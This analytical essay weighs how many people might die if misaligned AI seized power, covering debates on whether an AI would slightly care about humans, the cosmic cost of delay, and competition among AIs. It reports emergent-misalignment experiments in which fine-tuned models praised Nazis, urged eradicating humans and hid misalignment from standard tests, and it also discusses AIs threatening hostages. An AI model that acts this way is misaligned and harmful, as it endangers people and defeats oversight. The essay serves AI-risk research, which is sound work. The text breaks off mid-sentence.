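An AI learns from text that humans wrote, and developers reward it for how it treats people. Greenblatt thinks this could leave an AI with aims that are specifically about humans, including some that it could satisfy only by killing them. But Greenblatt considers this unlikely, and expects it to cause far fewer deaths than either industry or the struggle for power. One reason is that an AI reflecting on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than an attitude toward the particular people alive at the time. The same reflection could also remove a specific fondness for those people, which is a problem for optimists.

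An AI's aims need not be hateful for it to kill people. A commenter pointed out that if small preferences about people can matter, so can distorted ones. An AI might want to make the Earth more beautiful, more law-abiding, or full of intelligent life, and pursue this in a way that killed everyone on it. Greenblatt replied that an AI could do something destructive to the Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using fairly few resources. That would save people only if the AI also had some wish to keep them alive and its plans for the Earth didn't require changing the people themselves.

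### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have produced something that looks like hostility in existing language models. In an experiment reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples in which users asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws that it didn't mention. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). It also advocated eradicating humans (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

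Betley's team included two controls. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for harmless educational purposes. The educational examples contained nearly the same code as the examples that produced the effect, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code.

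One explanation is that the training brings out a malicious character that the model has already learned to imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same pattern of internal activity, which was present before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked this pattern during fine-tuning, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, the rate rose as high as 45.4%.

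Domingues and colleagues measured hostility toward humans separately from other bad behavior. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, one at a time, and compared each model's answers before and after on subjects outside its training. If *r* is the rate of anti-human answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their score is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer became anti-human. Averaged over the datasets, scores ranged from 0.462 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.000 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers trained models on the same prompts with good answers, overall misalignment barely changed.

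The two newest models had the lowest overall scores, but this is only weak evidence that the problem is going away. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of the model's unusual design. Ministral-3-14B, at the high end, also lost some of its general ability, which might account for part of its score. Starting from a better-behaved model doesn't seem to help much either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose original training had included different kinds of text about AI behavior. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after each of three kinds of bad fine-tuning.

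Some of these models also describe themselves as dangerous. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models' answers about their intentions with how harmfully they behaved, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. When asked what their goals would be without rules, misaligned models gave power-seeking and anti-human answers. The effect varied widely with the training data. On questions about intentions, models trained on bad answers to trivia questions averaged 0.92 for choosing harmful options, compared with 0.19 for models trained on bad code.

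Standard tests can miss misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the mixture. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when they instructed the model to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 25%, and to 43% for the newer GPT-4.1. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior did not remove this hidden misalignment.

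The exact percentages deserve caution. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on choices such as which AI model judged them. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and found that about 5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the basic effect with bad financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

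### How far do these experiments bear on a takeover?

Writing about exterminating humanity does not show that a model would work toward it. Most of these experiments score single answers to questions, while a takeover would require an AI to pursue an aim through a very long series of actions. Testing models as agents comes slightly closer. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) put a small open model, and three versions they had trained to follow a written set of principles, into simulated situations where the models could take harmful actions. Two of the trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often. The researchers had not yet rewarded any of these models for bad behavior, so the result is little evidence of how a misaligned model would act.

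The hostility in these experiments also looks shallow. A model that is friendly until someone asks it to write like a programmer has learned to play different characters in different circumstances, and doesn't have a settled hatred of people. An AI able to seize power would presumably have more stable aims, and developers are most likely to catch and retrain models that are openly hostile.

Still, the experiments make it harder to dismiss hostility as a projection of human feelings onto machines. Training that never mentioned harming people could bring out a malicious character in the models. If a far more capable AI settled into such a character, it might pass ordinary safety tests and reveal its hostility only in unusual conditions, such as a takeover. This supports giving hostility some weight in a forecast, but none of the measured rates can be used as the probability that a real takeover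 would be hostile.

### Threats against people as a way to influence others

An AI might also harm people to put pressure on someone else. If it expects to deal with aliens or another AI that would pay to keep humans safe, it could threaten to kill humans instead of selling their safety. Greenblatt also mentions that another system might make the threat and pay the AI to carry it out. He finds it unclear why anyone would take such an interest in a powerless group of people, and expects few deaths from this cause.

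Threats to kill hostages could raise or lower the death toll. Hostages are valuable only while they are alive, so an AI that made such threats would have a reason to keep people from dying in other ways. If the other party refused its demands, the AI would gain nothing directly by killing the hostages, but it might do so to make its next threat more convincing. Greenblatt expects that such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, which an estimate of fatalities would not include.

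## How much would it cost an AI to keep people alive?

People need little energy to stay alive. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, notes that a human being runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone's body, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Giving people room would also take little, at least from an AI that could spread beyond the solar system. Roughly 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. If each holds 100 billion stars, giving people a whole star would use one part in 2×10<sup>21</sup> of what the AI could eventually have.

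An AI would lose far more by delaying its expansion. If it paused to move people out of harm's way, or held back its industry to keep the Earth livable, it would send out its first probes later and so, as Soares points out, reach fewer galaxies. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that this delay is probably the main thing an AI would lose by sparing people.

### What does a delay cost?

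In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how fast galaxies are moving out of reach. Something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but none farther, because the space in between is expanding too fast. This limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. Since a sphere's volume varies with the cube of its radius, the reachable volume falls each year by about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, the figure also given in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

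A delay of *t* years therefore costs a patient AI about *t* / 5,000,000,000 of everything it could have reached.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number of galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 44 hours | 1 trillionth | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 200 trillionths, or a fifth of a billionth | 4 |
| 5 years | 1 billionth | 20 |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 | 4 million |

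Ord puts the yearly loss at about three galaxies, and the difference comes from rounding. The proportions are much the same for probes traveling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light, because slower probes would reach fewer galaxies even without a delay. The calculation assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Some evidence casts doubt on that model, and without the acceleration these limits might not apply.

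A delay would also waste starlight. The Sun should keep shining steadily for roughly another five billion years, so a one-year delay would waste about one part in five billion of its remaining light. The proportion is lower for small stars, which burn much longer. Counting this loss might double the figures in the table, but it would not change their order of magnitude.

Ord, writing about human civilization, concludes that there is little reason to rush. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of reaching the launch date by that much. The absolute loss is thousands of stars every second, but Ord thinks the relative loss is what matters for most purposes. The main dispute about slight care is whether an AI would also judge the loss in relative terms.

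### Earth, shelters or uploads

Some ways of keeping people alive would take more of an AI's resources than others. Greenblatt compares preserving the Earth, moving people into shelters while industry ruins the planet, and keeping people only as uploads.

| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's estimate | The same cost at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| A livable Earth | Probably under a billionth of long-run resources | A billionth is five years of delay |
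| People in shelters | Probably under a month of delay, very likely under a year | A month is 17 trillionths |
| Uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth of long-run resources | A trillionth is 44 hours of delay |

Christiano reached similar numbers in his reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people, and that keeping the Earth livable enough for them would slow it down by something more like a month than a year. At Ord's rate, that range of resources corresponds to delays of 44 hours to five years. The agreement with Greenblatt is not strong confirmation, since both were guessing how an unprecedented industrial boom would unfold. But the guesses could be badly wrong and the AI would still lose little by sparing people. If the delay were a thousand times longer than a month, or about 83 years, it would lose only 17 billionths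 of its resources.

Sheltering people might delay the AI very little if it built the shelters late. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt suggested that the AI could expand at full speed until it had plenty of industry, then build the shelters and move people in, pausing before then only as needed to keep them alive. If an economy puts all its output into growth, a project delays that growth by roughly the time the economy takes to produce what the project uses. If housing everyone took as much as the world now produces in a year, or about $14,000 per person, doing it today would delay growth by about a year. Once output had grown 32-fold, the delay would be about 11 days, and waste heat from a similar rise in energy use would barely have warmed the Earth.

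But people would have to survive until the shelters were ready, so the AI would need to keep farms, fertilizer plants and power lines running while it built everything else around them. If it acted on its concern for people only once the shelters were ready, few might still be alive.

Preserving the Earth would take more of the AI's resources because the AI would have to do most of its growing elsewhere. One commenter thought that starting from the Moon and then Mercury might be much slower than using the Earth. Greenblatt answered that the delay would probably be less than a year and should be less than three. If the move set industry back by two doublings and each doubling took a year, the AI would lose 0.4 billionths of its long-run resources. If each doubling took ten years, it would lose four billionths, so the estimate of under a billionth depends on fast growth.

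A trillionth of the AI's resources looks optimistic for uploads by the same measure. Storing and running the copies would take almost no resources, but the AI would still have to reach and scan billions of people before its industry killed them. A trillionth allows less than two days of delay. In the comments, Greenblatt said that scanning people and sheltering them would cause comparable delays. He thought keeping people physically alive might take anywhere from about the same resources as uploading them to a thousand times more.

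An AI that cared only very slightly about people might spare them in whatever way used the fewest resources. If it would give up 50 trillionths of its resources to keep people alive, it could accept a month's delay to shelter them but not a year's delay to save the oceans and forests. Greenblatt accepts that an AI might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter.

These figures leave out any danger living people might pose. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything to human sabotage would be as bad for the AI as five years of delay. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If that is too optimistic, the AI would lose more to security than to delay.

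### Peaches and apples

An AI might not spare people even if doing so took only a small share of its resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. Unless they especially liked variety, that person would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples. In the same way, if preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy, an AI will compare the Earth with the best other use of that galaxy, which stays just as useful however many other galaxies the AI owns.

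Suppose an AI values human survival as much as a million stars. If keeping people alive delayed its expansion into space by a month, it would lose about 30 billion stars, so it would let everyone die. If it could never leave the solar system, the same AI would spare them, because killing them would gain it at most a small part of one star's output.

Another commenter made a similar point about computing, arguing that keeping people alive would mean giving up a huge amount of computation but only a tiny share of the Earth's matter. A person of 80 kilograms might need 100 times that weight in supplies and surroundings. The commenter estimated that an advanced computer of the same total mass could do as much calculation in one second as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. But that much matter for every living person would be only about one part in 90 billion of the Earth's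 mass.

Greenblatt replied that the shopper has a slight preference for apples, which is different from what he means by slight care. An AI with slight care would still give up its tiny share of resources after learning that it was far richer than it had thought. Let *N* be everything the AI could reach, *c* the share of it that sparing people costs, and *v* the value of their survival, measured in the same units as *N*. An AI like the shopper spares people only if

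*v* > *c* × *N*.

If the AI is instead willing to give up a share *s* of whatever it has, it spares them if

*s* > *c*.

In the shopper's case, a bigger universe makes people more expensive. With care that commits a share, the size of the universe drops out.

Greenblatt points to humans as evidence that such care is possible. He thinks even people who lean toward utilitarianism probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their belongings when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. These people care about what they do to those who already exist, as well as how the universe's matter ends up arranged. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement would have no reason to favor humans, who were just the first to use the matter.

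His critics doubted that this carries over to a superintelligence. One thought that committing a share of resources makes sense for humans, or for minds whose competing parts bargain, but is a poor fit for AI systems trained by reward. Another considered it a human insensitivity to scale, and argued that a mind that applied it generally would lose many of its abilities. Greenblatt answered that an advanced AI might well have preferences that don't simply grow in proportion to resources, and that these could be very inhuman.

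Human behavior supports Greenblatt to the extent that it shows an intelligent agent can care in this way, but it is weaker evidence of how often AI systems would. The claim about lost abilities also needs more support than the critic gave it, because refusing to kill people for a billionth of one's wealth would rarely get in the way of anything else. But the peaches objection does show that an AI that simply wants as much of something as possible wouldn't spare people just because doing so takes few resources.

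Even an AI that cared enough to commit a share of its resources to keeping people alive might not do so if too many other causes competed for those resources. An AI that wanted to give a billionth of its resources to each of a trillion causes would have enough for only one in a thousand of them. The commenter who raised the peaches example made a different objection, that an AI might favor saving the Earth when asked once but have many chances to change its mind while carrying out the plan. If it had a 90% chance of staying with the plan at each of 100 steps, its chance of finishing would be about one in 38,000. An AI that could bind itself to a decision would not have this problem.

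### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes the argument, made by some people who want faster AI development, that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts about 4.5×10<sup>-10</sup> of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not give up the sunlight merely because it had plenty, just as Arnault would not send you $77 merely because he is rich.

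On that scale, a month's delay would cost the AI about $3, a year's delay $34, and Greenblatt's trillionth for uploads 17 cents. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to each of these sums. Arnault would spend the money only if he wanted to, and we can infer little about that from his wealth.

Yudkowsky also considers whether people could trade for their sunlight. Economists have shown that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Each country wants 30 of each, which would take Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trade. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvanian hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation assumes Sylvania keeps its land and its people. It doesn't show that Freedonia would gain more by trading than by taking the land,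 and a superintelligence could probably gain more by using the Earth's sunlight itself than by accepting anything people could offer for it.

The argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all the Sun's light. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI systems to keep trying until they solve hard problems. He compares them to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn though it has no emotions. Commenters replied that AlphaGo, a Go program trained to win by any margin, often gives away points once a win looks certain and finishes half a point ahead. Go programs trained to win by as much as possible play more ruthlessly. A persistent AI therefore would not necessarily want the last fraction of the Sun's light, since that depends on whether its goal can ever be fully met.

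Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example because he has given many millions of dollars to charity. Someone who predicted he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. A defender of the analogy replied that Arnault chooses which causes to support and is unlikely to choose you. Others pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, and that Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

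Commenters then disagreed about what makes humans special. One imagined an AI in the far future refusing to preserve the Earth because every earlier generation of machines would then want a world too, and because humans had preserved so little for the Neanderthals and chimpanzees. Another answered that the AI can't avoid deciding what happens to humanity, because people already exist. That distinguishes people from the other things an AI could spend the same resources on, but it helps them only if the AI gives some weight to what already exists.

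Yudkowsky later said that he meant to refute only the argument that the solar system's size alone would protect us, and he is right that it wouldn't. If an AI wanted people to live, he wrote, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. But his analogy with Arnault doesn't refute Christiano and Greenblatt's claim that an AI might care slightly about people and that this might be enough to save them.

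### When a small delay becomes expensive

Greenblatt says an AI with some motive to keep people alive might still let them die because it is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets around to acting on the motive. He estimates about a 20% chance that slight care would fail for reasons like these. The commenter who mentioned peaches disagreed, and thought slight care would fail by default unless an AI had some special feature that made that care matter.

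An AI would lose little by waiting only if it were extraordinarily patient. An AI that valued each year 5% less than the one before, as a human investor might, would lose about 0.4% of everything it hoped for by waiting a month, more than 200 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt expects trouble if the AI would lose much more than one part in a million by waiting a month. It would lose one part in a million with a discount rate of only 0.0012% a year, at which it would still care half as much about something 58,000 years away as about something today. Even a fully patient AI would lose about eight parts in a million by waiting a month if it expected a one-in-10,000 chance each year that something would destroy it before it could spread.

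Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. If much of what the AI wants will have lost its value by the time the takeover is complete, it has less reason to try and more reason to accept a deal with humans. This argument holds for a very impatient AI. But if the AI discounts the future by 0.0012% a year, ten years of preparation would reduce the value of what it hoped to win by only about 0.01%. It would have almost as much reason to seize power as a perfectly patient AI, but it would need to care about people tens of thousands of times more than the patient AI to accept a month's delay for them.

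To keep people alive, an AI would also have to base its spending on the wealth it expects to have later. A billionth of today's world output is about $120,000 a year, too little to feed a large village. If the AI gave people only a billionth of what it had at the time, nearly everyone would starve long before that share became generous.

A few days' delay would lose AIs almost nothing as a group, but an AI that delayed alone could lose a great deal to its rivals. Suppose two equally large AIs double their industry every year and will eventually divide all the reachable galaxies in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it falls about 6% behind, and its share drops from 50% to about 48.6%. That is nearly a billion times what it would lose if both paused for a month. If their industry doubled every month instead, its share would drop to a third. Christiano considers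 this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

If the AIs all agreed to pause building, they would again give up little by sparing people. Each would need to trust or verify that the others weren't building in secret. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry made the Earth too hot for people. But if the race began during the takeover, many people could die before the AIs reached an agreement.

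An AI might care slightly about people and still never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny, cheap aims unrelated to their main work. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, a billionth is $100, and a meeting about how to spend it would cost more. He thinks this failure is plausible in an AI but unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better able to handle such details. The size of the universe also makes the failure less likely, because a third of a galaxy may be a trivial share of an AI's prospects but would still justify a lot of thought about whether to spend it.

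## Would an AI care about people even slightly?

An AI could usually keep people alive by giving up a tiny share of what it had. In 2023 Christiano and Soares argued at length about whether a misaligned AI would care enough to do that, in the comments under an essay by Soares. Soares had argued in the essay that wanting all kinds of beings to flourish is a human value that other intelligent minds need not share. Christiano agreed that handing the universe over to AI would be a grave decision, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would rather have their atoms.

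Christiano used "kindness" to mean only concern for the wishes of whatever weak beings happen to exist. He measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend on them, and left trade and spite out of the argument. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way.

### Christiano's argument from human beings

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they care a little about creatures that can do nothing for them. Christiano thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the wishes of weak beings. A millionth of world output is about $120 million a year, and some animal charities each spend more than that. Anyone confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth has to explain why it would be a million times less kind than humans.

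Christiano also points out that human preferences are a jumble. If an AI's preferences were equally mixed, it would have many chances to end up with a kind one. With 1,000 unrelated preferences, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind would be 63%. But if the preferences all came from the same few features of its training, they would tend to be kind or unkind together, and the chance could be far lower.

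Evolution and training would not do much to remove such a small trait either, because an agent that gives away a trillionth of what it has performs almost exactly as well as one that gives away nothing. For the same reason, they would do little to create the trait directly, so Christiano thinks its presence depends mostly on accidents of how a mind forms.

Christiano anticipated several objections, including that if researchers can't align AI at all, they can't make it kind. He replied that humans evolved to be kind without anyone trying to make them so.

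Another objection is that his reasoning is like shooting at a barn and then painting a target around the hole, because any species could look at its own quirks and wrongly expect to find them in other minds. Christiano agreed that this would be a good reply to someone who concluded that AIs would like art because humans do. But any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so people aren't asking about kindness just because they happen to be kind.

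Human kindness might also be a side effect of attachment to relatives and babies. Christiano answered that training could have similar side effects, because developers reward models for doing what people like and for seeming kind. If kindness is instead a flaw caused by squeezing the plan of a brain into a small genome, training has flaws of its own, and nobody has shown that only the genome's flaws lead to kindness. He added that people can easily tell the strong from the weak and relatives from strangers, yet they care a little about all of them.

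A critic could still argue that kindness is an arbitrary aim, so it should make up far less than a trillionth of a typical mind's preferences. Christiano considers that a guess about which minds are common, and thinks even one observation is stronger evidence. If kindness were that rare, it would be a remarkable coincidence to find it in humans, the first intelligent species anyone examined.

This last reply is weaker than it looks, because building a technological civilization probably takes a cooperative species. Kindness could therefore be common among species that build AI and still rare among minds in general. But that would only make the human example weaker evidence, and it wouldn't justify near-certainty that an AI would have no kindness at all.

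Christiano found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human instincts while our ancestors were much less intelligent, and it has had little time to change them since. But developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness often made the AI perform worse in training, enough training would remove the kindness.

### Did human kindness depend on accidents?

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a set of circumstances that AI training doesn't reproduce. Early humans had to trade favors with their neighbors. They weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favors and kinship, so they relied on feelings that served roughly the same purpose. They understood other people by empathy, imagining themselves in the same position. Religion and belief in objective moral truth came later. As Christiano summarized the view, evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of being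 kind, and AI trained by current methods has almost none.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about honesty in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book. Keeping promises benefits people when their reputation is at stake. Genes for keeping promises only in those cases could not easily evolve, so people evolved a general dislike of cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, would give an AI the same dislike.

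Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes human kindness look less unusual. If ten factors each add a little, other minds would probably have some of them, or different ones with similar effects. Humans might well be an extreme case if kindness had depended on a single lucky factor.

The disagreement depends on how the factors combine. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent, even chance of being present in another kind of mind. The chance of slight kindness is 1,023 in 1,024 if any one factor is enough to produce it, but one in 1,024 if all ten are necessary. Christiano thinks their effects add up, since each seems able to make people a bit kinder without the others. This fits the wide variety of kind behavior in humans, but nobody has tested it on another intelligent species.

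Language models also have a connection to humans that aliens would lack, because they learn by imitating human writing. Developers then reward them for being helpful and harmless. Yudkowsky expects this to produce something only loosely related to kindness, much as evolution selected humans for eating well and reproducing, but they ended up liking ice cream and using condoms. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had just explained how weaker and less direct pressures made humans kind. He thinks arguments like Yudkowsky's could lower the chance that an AI would be slightly kind to 50% or somewhat less, but not to almost zero.

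### Caring in the wrong way

Soares accepted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But there are many ways to "satisfy" a weak being's preferences. An AI might grant people wishes that only the most careful could use without ruining themselves. An AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up.

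In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate more ways slight care could go wrong, without predicting any of them. The table adds what each would mean for the death toll.

| What the AI might do | Would people now alive die? |
|---|---|
| Grant every wish, without safeguards | Yes, once somebody wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Keep people apart and grant each of them limited wishes | Some might, and others might wreck their own minds |
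| Govern forever by the values of the 2020s | No |
| Steer people's development toward its own tastes | Only if the changes effectively replaced them |
| Count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes | Possibly, if it kept too little for humans |
| Upload everyone and leave the copies alone | Yes, for those who would reject this on reflection |

According to the supplement, very few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future. That seems right, but fewer things have to go well for people merely to survive. One commenter thought that nearly any measure of what humans want would reflect their wish not to die. Several outcomes in the table would make people miserable without killing them.

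Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If they aren't, there is no example of such kindness. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend the money helping the fish develop and learn the meaning of friendship. People who met a young alien civilization would probably want to teach it about friendship too. According to the supplement, even conservationists might edit nature to remove parasites that cause agony. An AI that wanted to preserve people could also want to change them.

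Christiano answered that most people who tried to help a creature and found that it hated the help would try something else. They would ask it what it wanted and avoid anything it considered as bad as murder. He thinks ordinary respect for self-determination would be enough, without a perfect theory of what people would want if they were wiser.

Soares replied that the danger was more gradual. People might agree to each step and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, like teenagers who gain the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. This is a serious worry about the long-run future, but Christiano was asking only whether people would suffer something as bad as death. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat toward thinking that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them, and said the argument supported a chance of at least one in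 1,000.

Another participant suggested that anyone afraid of harming aliens by helping them could leave them alone. An AI expanding its industry wouldn't have that option with people, because the expansion would kill those it left alone. To save them, it would have to make choices about how they live, and Soares expects slight care to go wrong in those choices.

### What the treatment of animals suggests

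How people treat animals is a reasonable test of human kindness because animals can't bargain with people or punish them. People pay for nature reserves and veterinary care, but they also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. A commenter argued that humanity spends far more on "animal wrongs" than on animal rights, so a small preference for kindness proves little if larger preferences work against it.

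Christiano made the more modest claim that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something, but wouldn't do so for arbitrarily small reasons. Meat, milk and leather are worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Farming therefore shows that people will kill animals they care about slightly when the benefit is large, but not whether an AI that cares slightly about people would kill them to gain a billionth of what it has.

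*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives another reason to distinguish how an AI would treat people from how people treat animals. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful from them, whereas a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humanity. Most species now at risk of extinction either take a lot of resources to preserve or are declining in ways that people fail to notice or coordinate against. The resources needed to preserve people would matter much less to an AI with access to other galaxies. People could still die through failures of attention or coordination, especially if several AIs shared power.

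Another problem is that an AI might care about humanity's survival but not about individual people. When biologists took the last wild California condor into captivity in 1987, only 27 of the birds were left. The species survived, which conservationists rightly considered a success. If an AI cared about humanity as people care about condors, it might be satisfied with keeping a few thousand humans and let the rest die. To prevent most deaths, it would have to care about the individuals now alive, which is the kind of care Christiano had in mind.

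Human kindness also varies widely. One commenter noted that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of ordinary people followed each. People are often kinder to members of their own group, and may show outsiders no kindness at all. An AI that learned from human behavior could learn this too, so resembling humans wouldn't guarantee that it cared about all of them.

### Would competition remove it?

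Even if the first powerful AIs cared slightly about people, they would build other AIs, which would build more. One commenter expected the AIs best at seizing resources to multiply, and thought caring about humans would be unlikely to help them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI development will meet the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in success. He expects selection to favor selfish systems. The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* disputes this argument.

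How quickly competition would eliminate care depends on how much output an AI diverts to people. Suppose two AIs start at the same size, and one puts all its output into growth while the other diverts a fixed share to people. By the time the first has doubled in size 100 times, an AI that diverts 10% has doubled only 90 times and is about a thousandth as large. If it diverts 1%, it is half as large. If it diverts a billionth, it is smaller by less than one part in ten million, which is far too little for selection to matter.

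Competition could still override slight care early on, if protecting people meant pausing while rivals kept building.

A tiny preference could also disappear by chance. If each generation of AIs had a 95% chance of passing it on, the preference would have less than an 8% chance of lasting 50 generations. An AI with the preference would want its successors to share it, and might check that they did. But under pressure to release a better successor quickly, it might not check for something so minor.

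The commenter who raised the problem also described two ways around it. A single AI might get so far ahead that it never faced real competition. Alternatively, patient AIs might compete as hard as they could at first, then act on their other values once they could make secure agreements. Waiting would work for a preference about distant galaxies, but if the AIs cared about people, those people might die in the meantime.

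### Would care survive reflection?

An AI might examine its own aims and revise them as it learned more. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Christiano that an AI of roughly human ability could plausibly have something like kindness, though he thought it unlikely. He did not expect that kindness to last as the AI grew more capable and thought harder about what kindness meant.

Habryka compared this with the way modern people think about gods. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that their descendants do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow. The descendants don't feel they have abandoned a value, because they no longer believe in such spirits. An AI might similarly conclude that "existing", "weak" or "preference" was a confused concept. Or it might direct its kindness toward an idealized version of a human and lose interest in the real ones. Habryka thought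 it more likely than not that, after enough reflection, he would give beings alive in 2022 no more weight than others that could exist instead.

Christiano pointed out that this prediction applies to people as well as AI. If reflection reliably destroys concern for those who already exist, humans who thought for long enough would also be willing to replace them all. He doubts they would, and thinks most people would doubt it too. Greenblatt agreed, saying he could imagine deciding that some copies of himself should stop running to free up resources, but not ending the lives of people who wanted to go on living.

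Another participant argued that agents avoid reflection if they can see that the result will horrify them, so an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development toward something recognizably kind. This works only if the AI can foresee the result. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans have adopted each technology that gave them more of what they liked, including those that allow sex without reproduction. Nobody had to decide to stop spreading their genes. An AI's care for people could similarly drift through a series of changes that each looked like an improvement.

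One commenter argued that reflection might go worse for an AI than for humans. Over thousands of years, people who received bad care complained or fought back, and philosophers and scientists learned from their complaints. After a takeover, people couldn't make the AI listen to theirs. Another commenter put the chance at about 50% that a mind with many motives would let one displace all the others as it settled its goals. If that happened, slight care for people would be among the first motives lost.

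Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has watched a mind revise itself far beyond human ability. This uncertainty gives a slightly caring AI a reason to keep people alive while it thinks, since it can't undo killing them. But they would be safe only as long as the AI kept its original goals.

### What do current models value?

Researchers can at least measure the preferences of existing language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of choosing the first one wouldn't distort the results.

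From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each model valued each outcome. They treated the value of an outcome as varying randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ[(*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model had no consistent preferences, this formula would predict its choices badly. It worked better for larger models. The largest ones also contradicted themselves less than 1% of the time, for instance by preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

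The team then varied the number of lives at stake. For each group of people, the value a model placed on *N* lives closely followed

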